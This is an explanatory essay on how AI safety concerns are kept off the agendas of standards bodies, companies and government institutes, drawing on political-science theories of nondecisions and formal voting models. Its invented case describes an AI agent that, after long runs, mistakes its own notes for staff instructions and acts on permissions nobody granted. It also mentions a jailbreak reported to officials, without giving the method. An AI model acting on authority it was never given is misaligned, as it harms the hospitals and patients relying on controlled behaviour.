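# Agenda control in AI safety institutions: how concerns are kept from decision, and which designs let them in

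## What it means for a safety concern to be kept off the agenda

Agenda control is the power to determine which questions or options a body decides, in what form and in what order. A body's agenda is the set of questions it will take up and decide, which is usually much smaller than the set people would like it to decide. Scholars of politics first developed the idea for legislatures and city governments. It matters in AI safety because a fairly small number of bodies decide how to handle the risks of advanced AI systems: committees that write technical standards, companies that build the systems, and government institutes that test them. None of them can decide how to handle a risk until someone there takes it up.

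In an invented case, an engineer runs AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for a group of hospitals. She finds that after about ten days of continuous work, an agent starts to treat notes it wrote for itself as if hospital staff had written them, and then acts on permissions that nobody gave. The safety tests she knows of last a few hours and would not catch this. She writes up the problem and sends it to a committee drafting an international standard on AI risk management, to the company that built the model, and to her country's AI safety institute, a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI and advises on its risks. She asks each of them for a test that runs for weeks.

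### Five steps from concern to decision

Before a body can decide on a safety concern, someone has to notice it, accept it as the body's business, frame it as a specific question, and schedule it.

For a concern to be noticed, someone who can tell what it is about has to read it. At the company, her report goes to the customer support queue, where a clerk files it with complaints about agents that lose track of their work. The standards committee's secretariat thanks her but doesn't forward the report, because nobody there is responsible for reading letters from the public. At the institute, a researcher reads it and thinks it might matter.

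Formal rules mainly affect which concerns are considered at all. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations in the field, do not set their own agenda but respond to proposals approved by their members, which are national bodies. The engineer therefore needs her national body to sponsor the idea. If it doesn't, the committee never receives a proposal to refuse. At the company, even if a colleague retrieves her report from the support queue, the safety team works from a published list of dangerous capabilities, and confusion about who wrote a note is not on the list. The policy containing such a list is called a frontier safety framework.

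A concern can also stay on the agenda in name but lose its point when it is reframed. The company's safety team hands the report to the product team as a reliability bug, and the product team adds a warning to the manual. The engineer had asked whether the company should release a model before testing it on long runs. The company has instead told customers how to set up an agent's memory, and that advice may be good.

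Timing can also keep a concern off the agenda. The institute's researcher persuades colleagues to run a three-week test, but the company gives them its next model two weeks before release, so the results arrive a week after the launch. Standards change even more slowly. Committees typically revise them every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, though a committee can start a revision at any time.

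Even at the last step, a concern can fail without anyone voting against it. A committee that works by consensus can drop a paragraph because its members can't agree on the wording. An executive can approve a release with an engineer's concern marked "monitor". A testing institute can confirm that the engineer was right and send advice that nobody has to answer.

Political scientists call what happened to the engineer at most of these points a nondecision, meaning that someone stifles or drops a demand before anyone formally decides on it. A gatekeeper is a person, group or rule that can stop a proposal before the deciding body considers it. The support clerk is a gatekeeper, and so is the rule that only members may propose. The engineer is an outsider, meaning someone with a safety concern but no seat, vote or guaranteed hearing in the body that would decide on it.

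Some outsiders are much better connected than others. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think tank's argument for compulsory testing, describes how the US government effectively suspended worldwide access to Fable 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, in June 2026. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The hospital engineer probably can't reach people who would listen, as that company could.

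### Who sits in these institutions and what they decide

Standards bodies write agreed descriptions of how to do something, such as how to manage the risks of an AI system. ISO and IEC are private organisations with a joint AI committee, in which national delegations have equal votes. Industry leads most of the work, and the committees proceed by consensus. Their standards are voluntary but can become binding if lawmakers refer to them. The European Union gives harmonised standards some legal force by presuming that products that meet them conform with EU law.

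AI safety institutes are part of government. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries. The institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and nonprofits, who test leading models before and after release. It decides what to test and what to tell ministers and companies about the results, but not whether a model goes on sale.

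Britain's AI Security Institute cannot compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. That month Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Access resumed after 17 days. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of a power to require access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when a company's safety assessment differs from the public one.

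Advice without legal force can still be influential. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs parts of a letter that the institute had sent the day before. It warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The transcript, which Byrne (2026) published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows that he then set out four principles for international talks, including independent checks on developers. But the letter had this influence because the Prime Minister chose to take it up.

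The American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026), and cooperation with it is also voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a presidential order, EO 14409, that keeps the voluntary approach and creates a classified government assessment of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence.

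A company safety review is the internal process by which a developer judges whether a model is safe enough to release, and with what safeguards. Employees usually run it and executives make the decision. Outside evaluators may take part, but the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" seems too strong, because government institutes also test models. But those institutes depend on the company for access, and the company ordinarily decides whether to release the model. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, urged companies, but did not order them, to hold back systems whose risks they could not adequately control, in remarks quoted in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing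 AI risks* (2026).

In a public consultation, a government body or parliamentary committee publishes a question and invites written answers. Anyone can usually reply, which makes it the most open of these institutions, but officials or committee members choose the question and decide what to do with the replies. For example, Richards (2025) answered a White House request for information on regulatory reform for AI on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Commons committee's current call for evidence is about Britain's part in securing a global convention on AI safety. The hospital engineer could write to either body about agents that misread their own notes, but neither has asked about that problem.

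### Three reasons why a concern goes unheard

Suppose six months pass and the engineer has heard nothing. Her concern may have been excluded by interest, because it threatened someone. A three-week test would delay a launch, and the manager who could have put the concern before the release review answers for the launch date. It may instead have been excluded by capacity, because the report sat in a queue behind four hundred others and the one person who understood agent memory had left. Or it may have been excluded by judgement, because someone competent examined the report, found that a faulty script at the hospital had been pasting the agent's notes into the staff's message channel, and rightly set it aside.

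These cases call for different remedies. More staff would help the overloaded office but would do little about the manager with a launch date, who could then turn concerns away faster. It would be more useful to give that manager's decision to someone without a stake in the launch, or to let someone else force the item onto the agenda. But if an office's only problem is overload, forcing items onto its agenda lengthens the queue. If the concern was kept off the agenda for sound reasons, it should stay off, and the engineer needs only a short explanation and a way to raise it again if she finds new evidence.

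The British institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). There may be good security reasons for this, but it could leave a person who sent in a concern unable to tell whether staff tested and dismissed it or never opened it.

A concern can also be kept off the agenda for mixed reasons. Third Way puts the US centre's budget at $15 million and considers it too small for reliable, systematic assessment of models, so lack of capacity would be the natural explanation for anything the centre missed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) calls the centre tiny and adds that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. But PBS News, carrying the same Associated Press story, reports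 that a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, which raised worries about independence. If a warning disappeared there, these facts would fit either a lack of capacity or an interest in ignoring it. Capacity is also partly a choice, because an organisation that would rather not hear certain concerns can leave the work of listening unfunded.

### Recall, load and the need for a filter

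Letting every concern through does not ensure that a review panel examines the well-founded ones, because its time is limited. Suppose, for example, that 200 concerns reach a panel in a year, that 20 of them are well founded, and that the panel has time to examine 50. If it takes them in order of arrival, and the well-founded ones are spread evenly, it will examine 5 of the 20. The other 15 will go unexamined for lack of time, even though no gatekeeper rejected them.

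If a competent screener picks the panel's 50 concerns, 15 of the well-founded ones might be among them. Recall, the share of well-founded concerns that a process brings to a decision, would then rise from 25% to 75%. Load, the number of weak or mistaken concerns that the process must also handle, would fall from 45 to 35 at the panel, though the screener's glance at all 200 also takes time. Beyond this point, raising recall usually increases load. If the screener passes 100 concerns, including 18 well-founded ones, recall reaches 90%, but the panel has 82 weak concerns to work through and needs twice the hours.

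Some filter will screen safety concerns whether or not anyone designs one, and recall alone doesn't show how well it works. If a screener catches 15 of the 20 concerns that belong on the agenda, recall is 75% whether the other five were missed through ordinary error or were the ones that would have delayed a product. In the second case, the process fails where the company has most to lose from listening.

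Recall is also much harder to measure than load. A panel can count the weak concerns it hears, but no one has a list of the good ones that never reached it. The most direct way to estimate their number is to have independent reviewers re-examine a sample of the concerns the gatekeepers rejected, which is possible only if the gatekeepers kept a record of them. Accidents give a poorer estimate because they can reveal a neglected concern only after the harm has happened.

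## Theories of power over the agenda

In the 1960s, American political scientists disagreed about how to study demands that leave no record. Baumgartner recalls in *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective* that the difficulty of studying power and influence split the discipline. The dispute grew out of research on who ran American cities. Pluralists held that many groups shared power. The best known pluralist, Robert Dahl, had studied New Haven, Connecticut, for his book *Who Governs?* (1961).

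*Power: A Radical View* (Lukes 2021, first published in 1974) describes how Dahl studied a series of decisions on redevelopment, schools and political nominations. For each decision, Dahl noted who had proposed the winning option, who had vetoed someone else's option, and whose proposals had failed, then counted each person's successes and defeats. Different people prevailed in different fields, and Dahl concluded that almost any dissatisfied group could find a politician to speak for it.

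This method can only count proposals that somebody put forward. If a researcher studied a standards committee's votes this way, the hospital engineer from the invented case would not appear among the losers, because the committee never received a proposal from her.

### From biased rules to demands that nobody forms

In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider argued that every political organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others, which he called the mobilization of bias. In a passage that Lukes quotes, he wrote that organisation brings some issues into politics while others are "organized out". This bias can arise without prejudice, because a committee needs rules about who may speak and which subjects it covers, and any such rules will make some disputes easier to raise than others.

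Schattschneider also thought that the result of a conflict depends on how many people join it. The winning side in a private quarrel wants to keep it private, while the losing side has a reason to involve more people. A later handbook chapter, *E. E. Schattschneider*, calls these the privatization and socialization of issues. An AI company that handles a safety report as a matter between itself and one customer has privatized the issue, whatever its motive, and the customer can socialize it by going to a newspaper.

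Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz turned this idea into a criticism of the pluralists. "Two Faces of Power" (1962) accepted that people exercise power when they win decisions, but argued that they also do so when they shape values and procedures so that only issues harmless to them come up for public discussion. "Decisions and Nondecisions" (1963) defined nondecision-making as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, institutions and procedures. It distinguished this from deciding not to act. A committee makes a decision if it votes to leave long-running tests out of a standard, but its rules may instead keep the question from ever coming up.

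Their 1970 book, *Power and Poverty*, defines a nondecision more narrowly, as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's own values or interests (reproduced in Hayes 2014, *Bias In Agenda-Setting*). People in power can stifle a demand before anyone voices it, keep it hidden, block it before it reaches the deciding body, or, if all that fails, sabotage it during implementation. This strict sense covers only exclusion that protects the decision-maker's values or interests, so it leaves out a letter lost in an overloaded office and a weak concern that a competent reviewer sets aside. In its looser sense, the word doesn't specify why someone dropped a demand.

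The example in the 1963 article comes from "Springdale", a small town that the sociologists Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman described in 1958. The town's school administrators had grievances but kept quiet, because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town traditionally settled everything unanimously, and that few of its leaders were professionals. Political scientists call this a response to anticipated reactions, because the administrators acted on what they expected to happen if they spoke, without anyone having turned them down.

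People also keep quiet for different reasons, which Bachrach and Baratz spend much of the article trying to separate. They imagine a Southern town in which white residents obey a federal court's order to desegregate. Officials and businessmen obey because they fear prosecution or a boycott, which the article classes as power. Moderates respond to authority because they find the ruling reasonable, or at least the judicial process behind it. Some people follow neighbours they respect, which is influence. Many others conform with little idea that they are complying with anything, and Bachrach and Baratz attribute this to manipulation. An employee who doesn't press a safety concern might likewise fear for her job, trust the company's review process, or defer to a senior colleague who finds the subject silly, and her silence would look the same from outside in each case.

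Lukes thought Bachrach and Baratz's account was incomplete because they looked for power only where somebody had a grievance, open or hidden, and presumed consensus where they found none. A person can also exercise power over others by shaping what they want. If people accept their position because they can't imagine another, or think it natural, they will never form the demands that a gatekeeper would otherwise have to block. Lukes called this a third dimension of power, after decisions and nondecisions, and considered it the most effective kind because it prevents conflict from arising.

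This theory is uncomfortable because it allows a scholar to tell contented people that they have mistaken their own interests. Lukes tried to limit the danger by requiring researchers to give grounds for thinking that people would have thought or acted differently without the exercise of power, and to identify how someone prevented this. One source of evidence is what people do when an opportunity appears. Lukes points out that Untouchables in India converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which offered a way out of caste discrimination, although observers often took the caste system for a case of genuine consensus.

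He also dropped the requirement that anyone intend the result. A drug company that unknowingly sells a dangerous medicine still exercises power over its customers if it could have discovered the danger, but cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking might be harmful. On this view, an AI developer that never looked for a problem would be responsible for not looking only if it could have discovered the problem at the time.

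### The objection that nobody can observe a nondecision

Nelson Polsby, a pluralist whose 1963 book Lukes quotes at length, pointed out that for every event that occurs, infinitely many others do not, and asked which of these non-events researchers should study. If they study outcomes that many people in the town wanted but failed to get, Dahl's method has a reasonable chance of finding them, because those people probably pursued them openly. If they study outcomes that they think people should have wanted, they have decided in advance what the study will find.

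Raymond Wolfinger, who had also done fieldwork in New Haven, took this criticism further in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971). If a theory predicts that people in a certain position will protest and they don't, either somebody exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and he saw no way to tell which. He added that the data a researcher would need are hard or impossible to collect, and that even the obtainable data don't support sensible conclusions about who has power.

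Bachrach and Baratz applied their concept of nondecisions so broadly in their study of Baltimore that it is difficult to think of anything the city's leaders could have done that would have counted against the theory. They counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. They also counted the warm support of the city's main business association for racial integration, because it deepened a split between middle-class and militant black residents. Wolfinger complained that, on the 1970 definition, a decision-maker seems to commit a nondecision every time he wins.

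New Haven shows the same difficulty in reverse. A commission of prominent citizens never objected to the redevelopment plans of the mayor, Richard Lee, and Dahl treated this as part of the evidence that business did not control the programme. His critics suggested that the commission might have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would dislike. Wolfinger replied that Lee had won its members over, and that by the early 1960s local people regarded the commission as under the mayor's control. The commission's silence is consistent with both explanations, so favouring one required other evidence about how Lee had dealt with its members.

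Anticipated reactions do not always protect the people in charge. Wolfinger notes that in Springdale a community club prodded the village board into acting. When supporters of a measure gathered enough backing, the board gave way because it feared they would run rival candidates at the next election.

In *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), Geoffrey Debnam objects to the concept of a nondecision itself, arguing that Bachrach and Baratz conflated covert control, in which somebody deliberately keeps an issue out, with the general bias of a set of institutions. Unlike covert control, a general bias may have no target, and it can work against the values of the decision-makers themselves. For instance, the rule that only national bodies may propose an international standard keeps out the hospital engineer, but it would also keep out a company with no national body behind it. Debnam concluded that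 researchers could study whatever was useful in the idea of a nondecision with the ordinary analysis of decisions.

Bachrach and Baratz anticipated part of this in 1963. They conceded that nobody can see a nondecision, but argued that an observer can see a grievance and the rules and values that stand in its way. Lukes adds that something can be hard to show and still have happened. Both replies seem right, but they only establish that research is possible. A researcher who has found a grievance and a biased rule still needs a case where the rule was absent to judge whether it made any difference.

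### Crenson's steel towns

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* appeared in 1971, the same year Wolfinger wrote that nobody had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. Crenson asked why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. According to Lukes, Crenson first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the social make-up of the population fully explained which cities acted.

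He then compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equal pollution. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its law, no strong party organisation. Gary had a strong party organisation and depended on one company, US Steel, which had built the town.

Crenson found that US Steel hardly had to act to keep air pollution off the agenda. For years nobody raised the issue, because people expected the company to object. When activists did raise it, executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then take no position. "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!" one activist told him. The issue eventually came up largely because the federal or state government threatened to act, and even then US Steel influenced the contents of the law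 without campaigning on it. Crenson concluded that the company's "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" had been enough to hold the issue back. A researcher who counted only proposals won and lost would have missed nearly all of this influence.

Two cities are too few to settle much, particularly when they differ in both industry and party politics, so Crenson turned to interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and it was also less likely to become one where industry stayed silent about it. Strong party organisations usually held the issue back too, because clean air benefits everybody a little and party machines preferred favours they could hand out to particular people. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party made the issue more likely to arise, apparently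 because the party could use it to bargain for industry's influence.

He also found that where people were preoccupied with business and industrial development, they tended to ignore dirty air. Activists who promote one issue may therefore keep another off the agenda without opposing it or even thinking about it.

Debnam admired Crenson's ingenuity and his attack on the pluralists' notion of indirect influence, but thought the survey reduced the 51 cities to "little more than statistical artifacts". A correlation across cities can show that an issue is rarer where industry looks strong, but not who kept it out of any particular city. For Debnam, a failure to act concerns power only if someone can show that it was intentional, and US Steel's silence is hard to read as intentional.

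Reputation is also awkward to measure. Wolfinger mentions a study of Seattle in which the businessmen with the greatest reputation for power mostly favoured a proposed law restricting compulsory union membership, but were afraid to support it in public, and it failed. The objection matters less in Gary, because Crenson claimed that the company's reputation itself kept people quiet, which it could do whether or not the company deserved it.

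A more serious difficulty concerns jobs. Lukes thinks people would obviously rather not be poisoned, but he also assumes that cleaner air would not mean more unemployment. In a town with one big employer, residents might well have doubted that. Some of them could then have chosen to stay silent, reluctantly and with a fair idea of the harm from the smoke. So Crenson gives good evidence that something other than the amount of smoke decided where pollution became an issue, but weaker evidence about how much of Gary's delay the company caused and how much was a trade-off that residents would have defended.

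### How issues get in

Gary did eventually act, after the thirteen-year delay that Crenson had to explain. Later scholars asked what changes when a neglected issue suddenly gets attention. John Kingdon answered in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three largely independent streams. In the first, officials notice problems, often because of a disaster or a change in a statistic. In the second, specialists work on proposals, which may exist for years before anyone wants them. The third, the political stream, consists of elections, changes of personnel and shifts in the public mood.

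An issue has its best chance when the streams meet, in what Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so much depends on policy entrepreneurs, people who keep a proposal ready and attach it to a problem when a window opens. Suppose an AI agent in another hospital acted on a permission that nobody gave, and a patient died. Officials would immediately look for a remedy. If the engineer had a workable plan for a three-week test, they might adopt it, but if she had only a description of the problem, they would probably choose another remedy that was ready. Kingdon's theory explains windows afterwards better than it predicts them, because an observer can usually tell that a window was open only after a proposal has got through.

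Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) examines why policy stays the same for decades and then changes abruptly, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium, after a term from evolutionary biology. During stable periods, a small group of specialists controls an issue, helped by its favourable public image. In the 1950s, a federal commission, one congressional committee and the industry ran American nuclear power, which the public associated with progress. Critics later drew attention to its dangers and took their case to courts, state regulators and other congressional committees. Each new venue brought more critical attention, which attracted further venues, and by the end of the 1970s the old arrangement had collapsed.

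Changing venue is often an outsider's most practical option because the original gatekeeper doesn't have to relent. The company that reported the Fable 5 jailbreak did something similar when it went to officials who weren't involved in the earlier safety evaluations. But opponents can change venue too, and an outsider without contacts may not know which office to try.

Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones (2006), in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas*, report that serious policy change becomes more likely when a government pays more attention to an issue. Political scientists once believed that governments took up issues only for show, but modern empirical studies refute this. How a government looks for problems also matters. Gupta (2016), discussing later work by Baumgartner and Jones, contrasts open-ended search with search by experts. Open-ended search finds new problems, but it also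 brings complexity and bigger government. Expert search is simpler, but leaves out important facts and can lead to misguided policies. This is much the same as the trade-off between recall and load.

In *Cultural Strategies of Agenda Denial* (1997), Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross rank the tactics people use to keep an issue off the agenda, roughly by the effort and risk involved. The easiest tactics are to ignore a demand, deny that there is a problem, or say that it belongs to somebody else. If those fail, opponents can attack the claim or the people making it, or placate those people by setting up a committee or fixing one conspicuous case. Threats and legal action take more effort and risk giving the issue the publicity its supporters want. The steel executives who nodded sympathetically in Gary never had to go beyond the easiest tactics.

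Honest people also do the things on this list. A company may call a report a customer-support matter because it is one, and an institute may set up a working group because it needs advice. When harms to chatbot users' mental health first came up, a developer could have said in good faith that they were a matter for clinicians, though some developers now test for them. Anyone who treats the items on the list as signs of agenda denial will therefore find it in every institution that has ever turned something down.

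### Three tests for an AI institution

Mathematical models and laboratory votes avoid much of the dispute over nondecisions because the researcher knows what everyone wants. Researchers studying a real company or testing institute don't have that knowledge, but they could find substitutes for it in the arguments over New Haven and Gary.

One test is whether a comparable body took up the issue. If the hospital engineer's own institute ignored her report, but another country's institute ran a three-week test after receiving a similar one, it is harder to argue that no reasonable body would have looked into it. The two institutes should have similar remits, staff and access to models. If the second has three times the staff, capacity may explain the whole difference. Comparing cases within one institution may be better, because institutes are few and differ in many ways at once, as Gary and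 East Chicago did. A researcher could check whether, among concerns that needed about the same amount of work, those that threatened a launch date disappeared more often.

It also matters whether somebody documented the demand. Polsby's objection is met if there is a dated report that was specific enough to act on and addressed to a body that could have acted, because the researcher no longer has to guess what people wanted. The engineer's request for a test lasting weeks would qualify, but a general complaint that companies neglect long-term risks would not, because nobody could say what acting on it would have involved.

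The researcher should also be able to trace where the demand stopped by finding the last person or rule to deal with it, what that person knew, and what reason they gave at the time. Debnam's distinction is useful here. If a manager removed the engineer's item from a release review, the researcher has to explain that choice. If the form had no category for the item, anyone's report would have met the same result, and the remedy is to change the form.

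A case could pass all three tests even though the decision to exclude the concern was sound. Another institute might have run the long test, the engineer might have kept every email, and the log might show which clerk closed her report. But if a faulty hospital script was pasting the agent's notes into the staff's message channel, the clerk was right to close the report, perhaps by luck. Someone independent has to assess the concern before anyone can call its exclusion a failure.

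The tests also miss the people Lukes had in mind, who never formed a demand, and the Springdale administrators, who had one and kept it to themselves. Lukes suggested watching what people do when the pressure on them eases. In an AI company, a researcher could compare what employees report before and after an anonymous channel opens, or interview people who have left. If former staff describe a worry that no current employee has ever put in writing, the researcher would have a specific concern to ask current staff about. That doesn't prove anyone suppressed the worry, since people also see things differently in hindsight.

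## Formal models and laboratory tests of agenda control

A researcher who models a committee sets its members' preferences, so she can change one rule, hold the preferences fixed, and work out what difference the rule makes. Laboratory experiments come close to this by paying people to prefer certain outcomes. The results are exact, but they apply to a real institution only as far as it resembles the model.

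### A gatekeeper on a line

Suppose a committee decides how much testing an AI agent needs before release, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (several months). Each member has a favourite point and likes other policies less the further they are from it. The median member, who has as many colleagues above her as below, favours 6. If members can propose whatever they like, the committee will settle on 6, because a majority prefers it to any other policy. The median member and everyone above her will vote for 6 over any lower policy, and she and everyone below her will vote for 6 over any higher one.

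Now suppose that a gatekeeper who favours 3 can stop the committee from considering the subject. He knows that if he allows a vote, the policy will move to 6, three points from his favourite. He therefore blocks the vote whenever the existing policy is less than three points from his favourite, that is, strictly between 0 and 6. At exactly 0 or 6, he is indifferent. If the existing policy is 2, the median member would like to raise it to 6, but she never gets to vote on it. If it is 8, the gatekeeper allows the vote because he prefers 6 to 8.

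Studying only this committee's votes would be misleading, because every recorded vote would reduce testing with the median member's support. She would also have voted for more testing wherever the policy was below 6, but those cases were blocked from reaching a vote. Bachrach and Baratz called such cases nondecisions, and in this example it is clear who caused them.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied a stronger power, the right to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The committee can accept the proposal or keep the existing policy, but it can't amend the proposal or make its own. Suppose the gatekeeper at 3 has this power and the existing policy is 2. The median member is four points from what she wants, so she will accept anything between 2 and 10. He offers 3, his favourite, and she takes it because it is a point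 better than 2. If the existing policy is 8, she is only two points from her favourite and will accept nothing outside the range from 4 to 8. His best offer in that range is 4. She is indifferent between 4 and 8, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. (If she didn't, he could offer 4.1.)

The more dissatisfied the committee is with the current policy, the further the gatekeeper can move it. If the current policy were at 7, he could move it only to 5, but if it were at 10, he could move it all the way to 3.

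In Romer and Rosenthal's model of local school budgets, a superintendent wants the largest budget that voters will approve, perhaps from a sincere belief in education, and the law fixes what the schools receive if voters refuse. Suppose the median voter would like to spend $6 million and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. She will approve up to $12 million if refusal leaves the schools with nothing, but only up to $8 million if it leaves them with $4 million. Most voters can therefore be better off when the authorities can raise some tax without a vote, because the schools then have more to fall back on if voters refuse.

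The fallback would matter in the same way to the hospital engineer. If a company's release panel must choose between adding a warning to the manual and releasing the model without one, members who want a three-week test will vote for the warning. If rejecting the proposal means holding the model back, whoever drafts it has to offer those members more.

Plott (1986), in *Dimensions of Parallelism*, describes laboratory evidence that fallbacks have this effect. From 1968, committees of airlines met every six months to divide landing and take-off slots at four busy American airports. They needed unanimity, and nobody was sure what the government would do if they failed to agree. Plott and two colleagues ran experimental committees whose members had the same preferences but faced different consequences of failure, and the allocations changed with the consequences. Unanimity also pushed members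 towards equal shares, so large carriers with good reason to grow usually shrank unless their fallback protected them.

### When the order of votes picks the winner

When a committee's options fit on a single line, the median member's favourite beats every other option, but it is not guaranteed to when they don't. Suppose a researcher, a developer's delegate and an official are choosing between a compulsory three-week test, a warning in the manual, and no rule at all. The researcher ranks the options in that order. The delegate prefers the warning, then no rule, then the test. The official ranks no rule first because she thinks it is too early for one, the test second, and the warning last because she thinks customers would mistake it for a solution, making it worse than useless.

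The test beats the warning by two votes to one, because the researcher and the official prefer it. The warning beats having no rule, because the researcher and the delegate prefer it. Having no rule beats the test, because the delegate and the official prefer it. Majority preferences therefore form a cycle, in which each option loses to one of the others.

The chair can get any of the three results by saving that option for the last vote. If she starts with the test against the warning, the test wins and then loses to having no rule. If she starts with the warning against having no rule, the warning wins and then loses to the test. If she starts with having no rule against the test, having no rule wins and then loses to the warning.

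Members can defend themselves by looking ahead. If the chair saves the test for last, the delegate can see that the warning would lose to the test in the second vote, but that having no rule would beat the test. He therefore votes against the warning, his own favourite, in the first round, and the committee ends up with no rule. But a chair who expects this can save the warning for last, and then members who look ahead will choose the test. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* reaches a similar conclusion about legislatures. Ordinary parliamentary practice allows types of agenda that give the setter more influence over strategic voters than earlier theorists thought. They had considered only one type, and believed that a setter was nearly a dictator when everyone voted sincerely but had much less power when everyone voted strategically.

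In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, the political scientist Richard McKelvey (1979) studies majority voting on policies that vary in more than one respect, such as the length of a test and the number of outside testers. He proves that a sequence of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other, which gives great power to an agenda setter who chooses the sequence. The conditions are fairly weak. Each member's liking for a policy must change without sudden jumps as the policy changes, and no two members' preferences may coincide locally. McKelvey adds that an agenda setter can generally reach even a policy that every member considers worse than some alternative.

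Suppose, for example, that three members dislike a proposal in proportion to its straight-line distance from their favourite, and that a difference of one week of testing matters as much to them as a difference of one outside tester. Member A wants 6 weeks and 1 tester, B wants 12 weeks and 1 tester, and C wants 6 weeks and 7 testers. The existing rule requires 8 weeks and 3 testers, and the chair puts each new proposal against the winner of the previous vote.

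| Proposal | Distance from A's favourite | Distance from B's | Distance from C's | Votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks, 3 testers (existing rule) | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | |
| 8 weeks, no testers | 2.2 | 4.1 | 7.3 | A and B |
| 12 weeks, 5 testers | 7.2 | 4.0 | 6.3 | B and C |
| 1 week, 5 testers | 6.4 | 11.7 | 5.4 | A and C |

After three majority votes, the committee has a rule that all three members like less than the original. To keep the new rule, the chair would have to close the meeting then, because all three would vote to restore the original.

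In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller argue that it is generally easier to lead a committee towards the middle of its members' preferences than away from it. They expect plausible agendas to end near the centre. McKelvey's theorem is therefore a better guide to what a chair could do with full knowledge of members' preferences and complete control over proposals than to what usually happens in committees.

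### The flying club

Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried out agenda control on a large flying club they belonged to, which needed to choose the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet. Earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members held strong and conflicting opinions (Plott and Levine 1978, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*). The club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting, and Plott and Levine were able to shape the agenda. Plott later wrote that only one member knew the agenda was designed to produce that member's favourite fleet. The club used the agenda and chose that fleet.

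In the voting process they studied, people choose between sets of options, which can eliminate a popular option early. Suppose a panel of five is considering four ways to deal with long-running agents: a three-week test before release, a six-month test before release, monitoring after release, or a warning issued after release. Two members like the three-week test best, two like monitoring best and one likes the warning best. The last three all rank the three-week test second, so it would beat any other option in a direct vote. But if the chair first asks whether to act before or after release, and members vote for the set that contains their favourite, "after" wins by three to two and the three-week test is eliminated.

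Not everyone compares sets this way. Some voters might try to avoid the set that contains the option they like least, and in this example "after" would win by more if voters generally disliked the six-month test. Plott and Levine's theory allows for such differences by assuming that each voter uses one of several decision rules with some probability.

To find out whether the agenda had affected the club's choice, they took members' preferences from a questionnaire circulated after the meeting and reproduced them in the laboratory, with changes that made it somewhat harder for the agenda to influence the result. Participants chose between letters of the alphabet, so that opinions about aircraft couldn't interfere. Each was paid according to which letter the group chose, and knew only their own payments. There were fewer options than at the club, but one agenda had the same mathematical structure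 as the club's. When the experimenters changed the agenda and kept the payments the same, the groups chose differently.

Plott and Levine concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". Plott was even more cautious in a later account. He thinks nobody can ever establish whether the agenda caused the club's choice. Inferring that it did requires assuming that members' preferences were close to those in the laboratory, and that people in both places turned their preferences into votes in the same way. More experiments, using other preferences, can address doubts about the first assumption. The second depends on a general theory of how people vote, which had held up in every laboratory test that Plott knew of. The questionnaire is also a problem, because members who filled it in after the vote may have adjusted their answers to the result.

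Even so, the laboratory groups show that an agenda alone can change a decision when nobody's preferences have changed. Plott and Levine acknowledged that they didn't yet know under what circumstances this holds.

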